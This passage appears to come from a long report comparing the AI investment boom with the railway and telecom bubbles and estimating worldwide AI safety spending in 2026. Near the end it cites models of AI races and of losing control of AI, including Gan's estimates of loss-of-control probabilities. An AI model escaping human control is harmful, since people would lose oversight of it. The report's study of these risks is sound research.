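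People in the industry kept repeating that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Over four years, that would mean 16 doublings, or more than 65,000-fold growth. Odlyzko thinks companies then made a second mistake by applying this rate to the whole network, when the internet was only a tenth of it. By 2002, when the sector crashed, only 2.7% of the fibre was in use.

This did not mean that companies dug 37 times too many trenches. They often leased or swapped fibre along the same route, so several companies could count the same miles as their own. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates these shared miles from the miles each company owned, and concludes that companies leased and swapped too much fibre but did not build too much physical network. Both findings can be true, since one trench can hold many fibres and adding more is cheap.

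The crash also hit some parts of the industry much harder than others. Odlyzko points out that revenue from telecom services was still growing, and wireless was booming. The collapse was among equipment suppliers, whose customers already had more than they could use.

According to Kshirsagar, later companies bought fibre cheaply and used it for decades. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that his impression was instead that much of the fibre was never used, because better fibre came along. The empty conduits did prove useful, at least in some cases, because companies could pull the newer fibre through them. He asked the engineers for better data, so the question is far from settled.

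How much the dot-com bust damaged the wider economy depends on the measure. Slok calls the recession that followed the mildest since the Second World War. Aldasoro and colleagues compared average growth during several investment booms with growth in the year after each, and found the largest drop after the dot-com boom. Both can be true because the economy had grown so fast during the boom.

### Can share prices do this without anyone being irrational?

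*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how rational investors could produce the rise and fall in stock prices seen in these booms, so that pattern alone does not prove that investors were irrational.

In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology is. Companies try it on a small scale, and the economy adopts it widely only if the results are good enough. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors don't ask for much compensation for the risk. As wide adoption becomes more likely, so does the risk that a failure would hurt everyone at once. Investors can't protect themselves from that by holding other shares, so they pay less for shares to get a higher return.

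Suppose investors expect a railway share to pay $100 in ten years and want a return of 5% a year. They will pay $61 for it. Good results then raise the expected payment to $180. Even if investors now want 6%, the share is worth $101. Further good results raise the expected payment to $200, but by then the whole economy is about to depend on railways, and investors want 12%. The share is now worth only $64. Its price rises by two thirds and then falls almost all the way back, even though the news about railways is good throughout.

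Investors in the model never expect this fall. Most new technologies don't transform the economy, and the shares earn a fair return on average. The pattern looks inevitable only because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

The internet boom fits the model fairly well. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's volatility tripled and its beta, a measure of how strongly shares move with the whole market, doubled. American productivity growth picked up after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in American railroad shares before 1857. But it is hard to observe when an economy adopts a technology, and they seem to date adoption partly from share prices, which makes the model easier to confirm.

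This explanation fits the British railway mania less well. In *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (2010), Campbell and Turner built a daily index of railway share prices, tested whether a growing risk of this kind caused the rise and fall, and found little evidence that it did.

The model also explains only share prices. Rational investors might mark down telecom shares because the internet had become important to everyone, but that doesn't explain why companies built so much more capacity than they could sell. Still, a research budget that depends on selling shares loses money in a crash, whatever the cause.

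### How British railways got safer signals and brakes

The railway mania added thousands of miles of track, but it did little to spread the safety equipment that later became standard. Most early railways kept trains apart by time. A signalman held each train until a set number of minutes had passed since the one before it. If the earlier train then broke down out of sight, the driver of the train behind had no warning. Block signalling keeps trains apart by distance instead. The line is divided into sections, and signalmen telegraph one another so that they let only one train into a section at a time.

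In 1842, William Fothergill Cooke, a pioneer of the electric telegraph, proposed using it to keep two trains from being on the same section of track at once. A railway in Norfolk was doing this by 1844, before companies built most of the mania's lines. But many railways kept separating trains by timed intervals for decades. In 1861, three trains left Brighton within a few minutes of one another, and 23 people died when two of them collided in Clayton Tunnel.

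Lack of money doesn't explain very well why block signalling took so long to spread. By 1860, on Odlyzko's figures, the railways' revenue had recovered to £2,530 per mile, slightly more than in 1845, and to 7.6% of invested capital. The British economy was also ten years into a boom that lasted about a quarter of a century.

Brakes followed a similar course. On early trains, only the locomotive and a few vans had brakes, and separate crew members worked them by hand. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every carriage at once. A royal commission on railway accidents tested several designs near Newark in 1875, and from 1878 Parliament made companies report which brakes they used, but didn't yet make them use any. Companies argued over which design was best, and some chose cheaper brakes that stopped working if the train came apart.

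On June 12, 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones ahead, but the brakes on the rear carriages no longer worked once they were separated from the engine. The carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train, which had left after a timed interval, and 80 people died. By the end of August, Parliament had passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which let the government order companies to adopt block signalling on passenger lines and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that came on automatically if anything failed.

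Before the 1889 act, the large English companies had already installed block signalling on most of their busy lines, after earlier accidents and years of pressure from government inspectors. Accidents also cost them money, because an 1846 law let the families of people killed through negligence sue. The 1889 act mattered most for the companies that had held out, many of them small or poor.

Accidents and regulation therefore seem to have mattered more than prosperity, although this is an inference from the order of events. Prosperity probably made the equipment easier to pay for once a company had decided to buy it. It is hard to tell whether the mania itself helped or hurt, because its investment peaked 42 years before the act.

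### How the dot-com crash reached research budgets

The evidence on research spending is more systematic and closer to the case of AI. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen studied the boom in research and development (R&D) in *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009). Privately funded R&D in American industry rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to 1.9% in 2000, then fell to about 1.7%. Seven high-tech industries, including software, computers and drugs, accounted for almost all of the rise.

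Lenders dislike funding R&D because its results are uncertain and it leaves them little to seize if the company fails. High-tech companies therefore pay for it mainly out of cash flow or by selling shares, and both sources of money rose and fell sharply around 2000. Brown and colleagues estimated how each company's R&D responded to its cash flow and share sales, after allowing for its previous R&D and revenue. They compared young companies (listed for 15 years or less) with older ones.

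Young companies' R&D rose and fell substantially with both sources of money, while older companies' R&D did not respond significantly to either. The effects on young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the national R&D boom and much of its reversal.

R&D moved with finance at younger companies but not at older ones in the same industries. If better research opportunities were the main reason share prices and R&D rose together, R&D should have moved with finance in both groups. The difference between them is much stronger evidence that finance affected R&D than the fall in R&D after the crash alone. The study doesn't separate types of research, so it can't show whether companies cut long-term work before work on their next products.

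#### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947, is the best-known research laboratory to go through the telecom bust. For most of its history it belonged to AT&T, which funded it with profits from its telephone monopoly. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, along with most of Bell Labs, so the laboratory lost the protection of a large, steady business just before the boom.

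The telecom bust hit Lucent hard. Its revenue fell from about $21.3 billion in the financial year 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003, and its R&D spending fell by almost 60%, from about $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Because revenue fell slightly faster, R&D rose as a share of revenue, from about 16.5% to 17.6%, so the share alone would wrongly suggest that Lucent was protecting research.

Most of that money went on developing products, so these figures don't show exactly what happened to basic science, which declined more slowly. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and in 2008 *Nature* reported that Bell Labs had only four scientists left in basic physics. By then the company was withdrawing from the field altogether.

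The bust was only one reason Lucent cut basic research. The company had already warned investors of disappointing results in January 2000, two months before the Nasdaq peaked, and competitors were beating it in optical equipment. Without the bust, it might still have made cuts, though probably smaller and slower ones.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

AI chips lose their value much faster than track or fibre. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote of data centres that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". Kshirsagar estimates that a chip lasts one to three years, based partly on an unnamed Google engineer's view of how quickly chips wear out. The rents on Oracle's older chips suggest that this estimate is too low.

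Even a six-year life for AI chips is short by the standards of the earlier booms. By the end of 2001, telecom capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of about 125. If all traffic had then doubled every year, it would have needed seven years to catch up. Fibre could still be used after that long, but almost any chip would be obsolete. A similar glut in AI would therefore destroy more of the original investment.

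A glut of AI chips would also clear faster than a glut of railway track. If a fifth of all AI chips wore out each year and nobody bought new ones, about half of the capacity would be gone in three years. Track lasts much longer, so too much of it can depress an industry's earnings for a long time. A bust in AI might be deeper for chip makers than the railway bust was for track builders, but shorter for the companies that rent out computing.

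A data centre's building and grid connection could serve several generations of chips, much as the empty telecom conduits served newer fibre. But the building is only about a quarter of the cost.

The companies investing are different too. A railway company in 1847 had no other business to fall back on, and neither did most of the new phone companies in 2000. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large profits from advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing. In this respect, Google DeepMind is closer to Bell Labs under AT&T than to Bell Labs under Lucent. This protection is weakening as capital spending uses up the profits, but a company with other income can at least choose to keep its researchers.

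OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the young companies in the R&D study, since they depend on outside investors to cover the costs that their revenue doesn't. But they are much larger than those companies were, and Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than most start-ups' revenue. So the study is a good guide to which labs are most exposed, but not to how much they would cut.

The railways also suggest that money may get tightest before investment falls very far. Shareholders kept paying for construction for years after share prices started to fall, because the companies had already committed to it. AI companies have also made large commitments. If revenue disappoints, a company may have to keep paying for chips and power and look for savings in whatever is easier to cut, such as hiring. This remains conjecture, because nobody has yet seen it happen to an AI safety team.

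AI safety research has no exact counterpart in either boom. Railway companies could buy signals and brakes that already worked, while many of the methods that AI companies may need don't exist yet. Railway deaths were also easy to see and to blame on particular equipment, which helped Parliament act within three months of Armagh. A failure in an AI system could be much harder to trace. Bell Labs did research with slow and uncertain rewards, but nobody expected its physicists to prevent a disaster, so cutting them carried a different kind of risk.

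## How much is spent on AI safety and who pays for it

Worldwide spending on AI safety in 2026 is probably between $2 billion and $7.5 billion, most of it for computing at a few frontier labs. AI companies don't publish their safety spending, so this range is based on one published percentage, some company accounts and a lot of guesswork. Lucent's accounts, by contrast, included its research budget, so outsiders could see how far that budget fell.

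### Anthropic's 6%

Safety work took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The percentage comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published on September 17, 2026.

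Two accounts agree on the 6% but disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven research. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, describes it as safety's share of the computing used in AI-led research. EconoTimes' reading seems more likely, because Anthropic also discussed limiting how much computing AI research agents may use, and such a limit would require knowing their share.

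One week may not be typical, since a large training run could push safety's share down for months. Anthropic also decided what counted as safety. 박 explains that an outside check would require the company to publish its definitions and let someone rerun its sorting program on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify such figures. The company called computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

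Converting the 6% into dollars requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on computing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. For the third quarter, Dina (2026) put computing at 58% of revenue, or about $9.9 billion, in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That agrees with Josh You's figure of nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

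If the fourth quarter resembles the third, the company's computing bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion. Most of the bill went to research in the first half. If research takes between half and three quarters of it over the whole year, safety computing, at six percent of the research share, would cost $0.9–1.3 billion. That is probably more than all the world's donors give to AI safety in a year.

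No other frontier lab has published a comparable share. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it also devotes half to three quarters of that to research, and 1–6% of its research computing to safety, its safety computing will cost $0.25–2.25 billion. Doubling this to cover Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gives $0.5–4.5 billion. The 1% and the doubling are guesses, and they account for most of the uncertainty in the worldwide total.

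### Staff, papers and grades

Estimates of safety staff are rough too. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, but his count included people at nonprofits and universities, and about 500 of the workers did non-technical work such as policy.

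If the frontier labs employ between 300 and 600 safety staff, and each costs between $500,000 and $1.5 million a year, the total staff cost is between $150 million and $900 million a year. At Anthropic's rate of spending, computing probably costs more than the people who use it, so an estimate based only on headcount leaves out a large part of the budget.

Safety publications are easier to count than safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) seems to answer the question directly.

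The analysis covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and a statistical model estimated how the share of each company's work that was about safety changed over time. Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly.

These trends are weak evidence about budgets. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that the count left out, so its decline may be smaller than it appears. Labs also keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, which inflates safety's share of what they publish. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year.

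For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies' practices on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F. The grades don't measure spending, since a company could spend heavily on research and still lose marks for weak whistleblower protection. But the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is a good reason not to assume that every lab spends as much on safety as Anthropic.

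### What donors give

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical research over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. That equals $96 million a year, but the plan was for a single round of grants. Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI policy.

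The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in its 2025 round, most of them for AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. If 1% of the $25 billion went to safety each year, that would be $250 million a year.

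Fortune (2025) reported a finding by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, that Moskovitz, Tallinn and a few others had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt's later map reaches about $2.9 billion, but that total combines past donations and projected ones, so it is not an annual budget. Weiss-Blatt also tracks groups that campaign for regulation, which a count of research spending would leave out.

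Donors will plausibly give $200–600 million to AI safety in 2026. The low end is somewhat above the combined rate of giving from Coefficient Giving's technical research round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The high end allows for policy grants, smaller donors and early payments from the OpenAI Foundation. Much of this money depends on the value of technology shares, and pledges of Anthropic stock could add a lot more in later years.

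### What governments spend

The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest known budget of any government body that tests AI for serious risks, at about £66 million ($88 million) for the financial year 2025–26. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is far smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

Canada, Japan, Singapore and the European Union have similar bodies, and research councils fund some academic work. A reasonable guess is that all governments together spend $100–200 million a year. Adding this to the other estimates counts some money twice, because donors and companies share the cost of some of the UK institute's grants.

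### A rough total

| Source of spending | Estimate for 2026 ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing | 0.9–1.3 | One week's safety share, applied to a year's bill |
| Other labs' computing | 0.5–4.5 | Mostly guesswork |
| Safety staff at labs | 0.15–0.9 | Assumed headcount and pay |
| Donors | 0.2–0.6 | Grant rounds and plans, plus judgement |
| Governments | 0.1–0.2 | Two known budgets, plus a guess |
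| Total | about 1.9–7.5 | |

Total spending on AI safety in 2025 was perhaps $0.7–3 billion. Josh You found that computing spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so the same safety shares would have cost much less in 2025. This calculation assumes that safety's share of computing stayed constant, so it can't show whether safety spending kept up with the boom.

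### Why totals disagree

Estimates of AI safety spending depend on whether they include work that also makes AI easier to sell. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on detecting deception, $300 million on blocking misuse and $600 million on training its models to follow instructions. Its safety budget is $100 million if only the first counts, $400 million if blocking misuse counts too, and $1 billion if everything does. Reading the project descriptions may not be enough to decide what counts, because safety research can also help a lab build more capable models.

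Without spending on computing, the table's estimate for 2026 is far lower, at $0.45–1.7 billion. This may explain why the field looks tiny to people who count only grants and staff, while a lab can truthfully describe a large safety effort.

Promises also cause confusion. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. If its computing power has since tripled every year, as its spending on computing has, it had 27 times as much by July 2026. Even if OpenAI had delivered the whole pledge at once that month, the pledge would have taken only 0.7% of the company's computing power.

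### The same budget as 6% or 0.2%

The choice of denominator can change the safety share even more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, evidently Anthropic's, as showing that at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing spending went to research, and 6% of that went to safety, safety computing would have cost about $430 million in the quarter.

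| Denominator | Amount in the quarter | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing | $7.2 billion | 6% |
| All of Anthropic's computing | $9.9 billion | 4.4% |
| All of Anthropic's operating costs | $17.6 billion | 2.5% |
| Capex of the five largest spenders | about $200 billion | 0.2% |

The first share is the most useful for judging a lab's research priorities. It is also the closest to the measure Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used in 2024, when they proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise its share more than fivefold to reach a third.

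The second share can be compared with the 5% of a lab's computing that Gan assumes goes to safety, with 50% going to making models more capable and 45% to customers. The third share understates Anthropic's effort because operating costs include salaries, while the $430 million leaves out safety staff. The last share compares one company's safety work with a whole industry's construction. It is fairer to divide estimated worldwide safety spending of $1.9–7.5 billion by the year's $800 billion of capex, which gives 0.2% to 0.9%.

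### How much would be worth spending

None of these shares shows whether safety spending is too low. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) approached that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking what people would pay to avoid dying. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

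In Jones's model, a typical person with income y spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)]βV,

where u is the benefit from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts the future. The risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and k measures how effective the spending is. The baseline assumes a 1% risk after ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The model gives no weight to future generations.

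Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best choice is 8.3%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best choice averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. One percent of US GDP is about $315 billion, at least 40 times the estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2026.

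But the baseline result conflicts with the model's valuation of the benefit. In the paper, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice the maximum benefit. The March 2025 version appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

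If the cost is counted in all ten years, the best choice at a 1% risk is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though those answers were not limited to the next ten years. Valuing one future generation as well would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP even at a 1% risk. Spending far more can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or people not yet born are given some weight.

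The assumption about how much spending reduces risk is harder to fix, because nobody knows what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve. The formula also implies that spending $5 billion a year for ten years would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.0006 percentage points. The model greatly undervalues the first few billion dollars if a few cheap research projects could do much more than that, and it could overvalue the next hundred billion if the field lacks good projects or qualified researchers.

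The model also takes AI development as given, so it can't compare safety research with slowing AI down. And it values the death of everyone at once by scaling up what people pay to avoid small personal risks, though losing everyone may be worse than the sum of individual deaths.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the value of future generations. A lab has less reason than a government to spend this money, because most of the people protected would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Jones thinks the result is almost certainly inefficient and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

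## How an investment race can squeeze safety work

Competition gives a lab another reason to spend less on safety than the public would want. The chips and researchers it assigns to safety, and the weeks it takes for testing, could instead help it keep up with its rivals, and investors may reward labs that keep up. These pressures are all plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

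### Computing power

A lab can use its chips to serve customers, develop stronger models or make its models safer. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that the company says demand has historically exceeded capacity. During a shortage, extra computing for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research.

The best evidence of a squeeze would be a record of which requests for chips a lab refused and how it used those chips instead. The closest available record comes from OpenAI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced the team at the centre of OpenAI's 20% computing pledge. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

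Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

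It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so the new team wasn't necessarily entitled to all of the computing power. The company didn't answer Kahn's questions. Chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep growing as the stakes rose. They emphasized testing models under development over theories about future ones.

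The refusals are good evidence that a safety team can lose an internal fight for chips, but weaker evidence that competition between companies was the reason. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, though another said the problems had existed from the start. Kahn doesn't report what OpenAI used the chips for instead.

Gan's model roughly estimates how much progress a lab would lose by giving more of its computing to safety. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing used. If a lab doubles safety's share of its computing from 5% to 10% by cutting capability research from 50% to 45%, capability research slows by about 5%. Because the lab keeps adding chips, work that would have taken 18 months takes only about two and a half weeks longer. If these assumptions are roughly right, a lab with a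 lead of a few months could double its safety computing and stay ahead.

In the model, the extra computing could also do a lot of good. In Gan's scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received, and the lab does more safety research early on. This lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is smaller. The starting risks and the effectiveness of the research are assumptions.

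### Pay

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers like that could draw researchers away from safety, or make them too expensive for a safety team to hire. Good evidence of this would be safety researchers moving to better-paid capabilities work, or safety jobs staying empty because the pay is too low.

Higher pay can also squeeze safety work without reducing safety spending. Suppose a safety team has $30 million for salaries and pays each researcher $1 million. If rival offers push the going rate to $1.5 million, the same budget pays for 20 people instead of 30. If the lab raises the budget to $45 million to keep all 30, it will report 50% more safety spending for the same amount of work.

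Researchers also leave for reasons unrelated to money. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months before the team ended, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leadership. These departures don't show how many researchers left safety work for higher pay, so the size of the effect of pay is conjecture.

### Time for testing

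An outsider can't tell whether competition shortens safety tests without knowing when each model was ready, how long testers had and which tests they had to skip. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its new models from several months to a few days. This is evidence of haste, although better tools might let testers do the same work faster.

When AI progress speeds up, a lab that spends the same amount of time on testing falls further behind rivals that skip it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose a lab used to finish a new model every six months and spent six weeks testing it. If labs now finish one every three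 months, a rival that skips six weeks of tests gains nearly half a development cycle, up from nearly a quarter.

### Investors' demands for growth

Investors could squeeze safety work by pressing a lab to cut it, or by selling their shares when the lab slows down. Board papers might reveal direct pressure, and share prices can give some evidence of selling.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's training to improve safety. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise may have come from other news, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders were eager to punish the delay.

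Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic's interests conflict with its moral concerns, noting that Amodei's worries about AI had not led the company to delay its public share sale. But the sale raised $81 billion, some of which could pay for safety work. The sale shows that Anthropic wanted capital, but it doesn't show what shareholders made the company give up in return.

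### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

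A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, so skill matters more than cutting corners when μ is large.

Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

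s = μ/(en).

If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety. With e and μ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but it has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and its safety level is s, the runner-up could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up will therefore hold back only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can set its safety as high as 0.3 if enmity is 1, or 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

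In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for all three versions, with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
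| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster in every case. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

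Teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capability or their own, because teams that learn who is ahead can see when cutting corners could change the result. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, an 8% risk if each knows only its own, and a 23% risk if each knows both.

Frontier labs probably know a lot about one another, since they publish test scores and customers can compare their products. Their leads are also short. The model suggests that this combination is dangerous, but its percentages aren't forecasts for AI, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on its scales. It also leaves out budgets, so it explains why a team might skip precautions but not how much money the team would save by skipping them.

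### When safety slows a lab down

All of these results depend on safety lowering a team's score. Suppose that full safety lowers the score by k points instead of 1. Teams that know nothing then choose a safety level of μ/(ken). With five teams and e and μ equal to 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%, and cutting it to 0.2 removes the risk. Safety research can therefore weaken the pressure to skip precautions if it makes them cheaper or faster.

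*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how the price of computing interacts with the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that isn't. In the paper's model, firms buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the basic contest formula.

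If a firm spends Xₚ units of computing on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α / p^θ.

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

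Suppose that α and β are both ½ and that cheap computing leads a firm to double the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is ½, the firm's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%. If θ is 2, they worsen by 29%, so a 10% risk of disaster would rise to about 14% even though safety's share of computing had not changed. To keep the risk at 10% when θ is 2, the firm would have to quadruple its safety computing each time it doubled its performance computing.

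More generally, when the firms are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is below it. An investment race should eventually make computing cheaper by adding capacity, so it could improve or damage safety, depending on θ. Jensen and colleagues tried different values of θ but didn't estimate it. They point out that θ could even be negative if customers buy only products that are both capable and safe, as they might with self-driving cars.

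A small discount for just one firm can make everyone less safe, but a large enough one reduces the risk to almost nothing, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. Circular financing resembles such a discount when a supplier helps one lab buy its chips, but it probably doesn't give any lab a secure lead, because suppliers are funding several competing labs.

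### What people inside the labs say

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow the acceleration of this research on its own. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

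This is better evidence than a complaint from outsiders, because some of the signatories help decide how labs use their staff and computing power. But the signatories described pressure to move fast, not cuts to safety budgets. Companies also have an interest in blaming competition for choices they might have made anyway.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

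Hubinger would be well placed to know about such a plan. But the lack of one could mean that the problem is hard, not that the company has underfunded safety research. Coxon's departure didn't shrink a safety team, since he worked on making models more capable.

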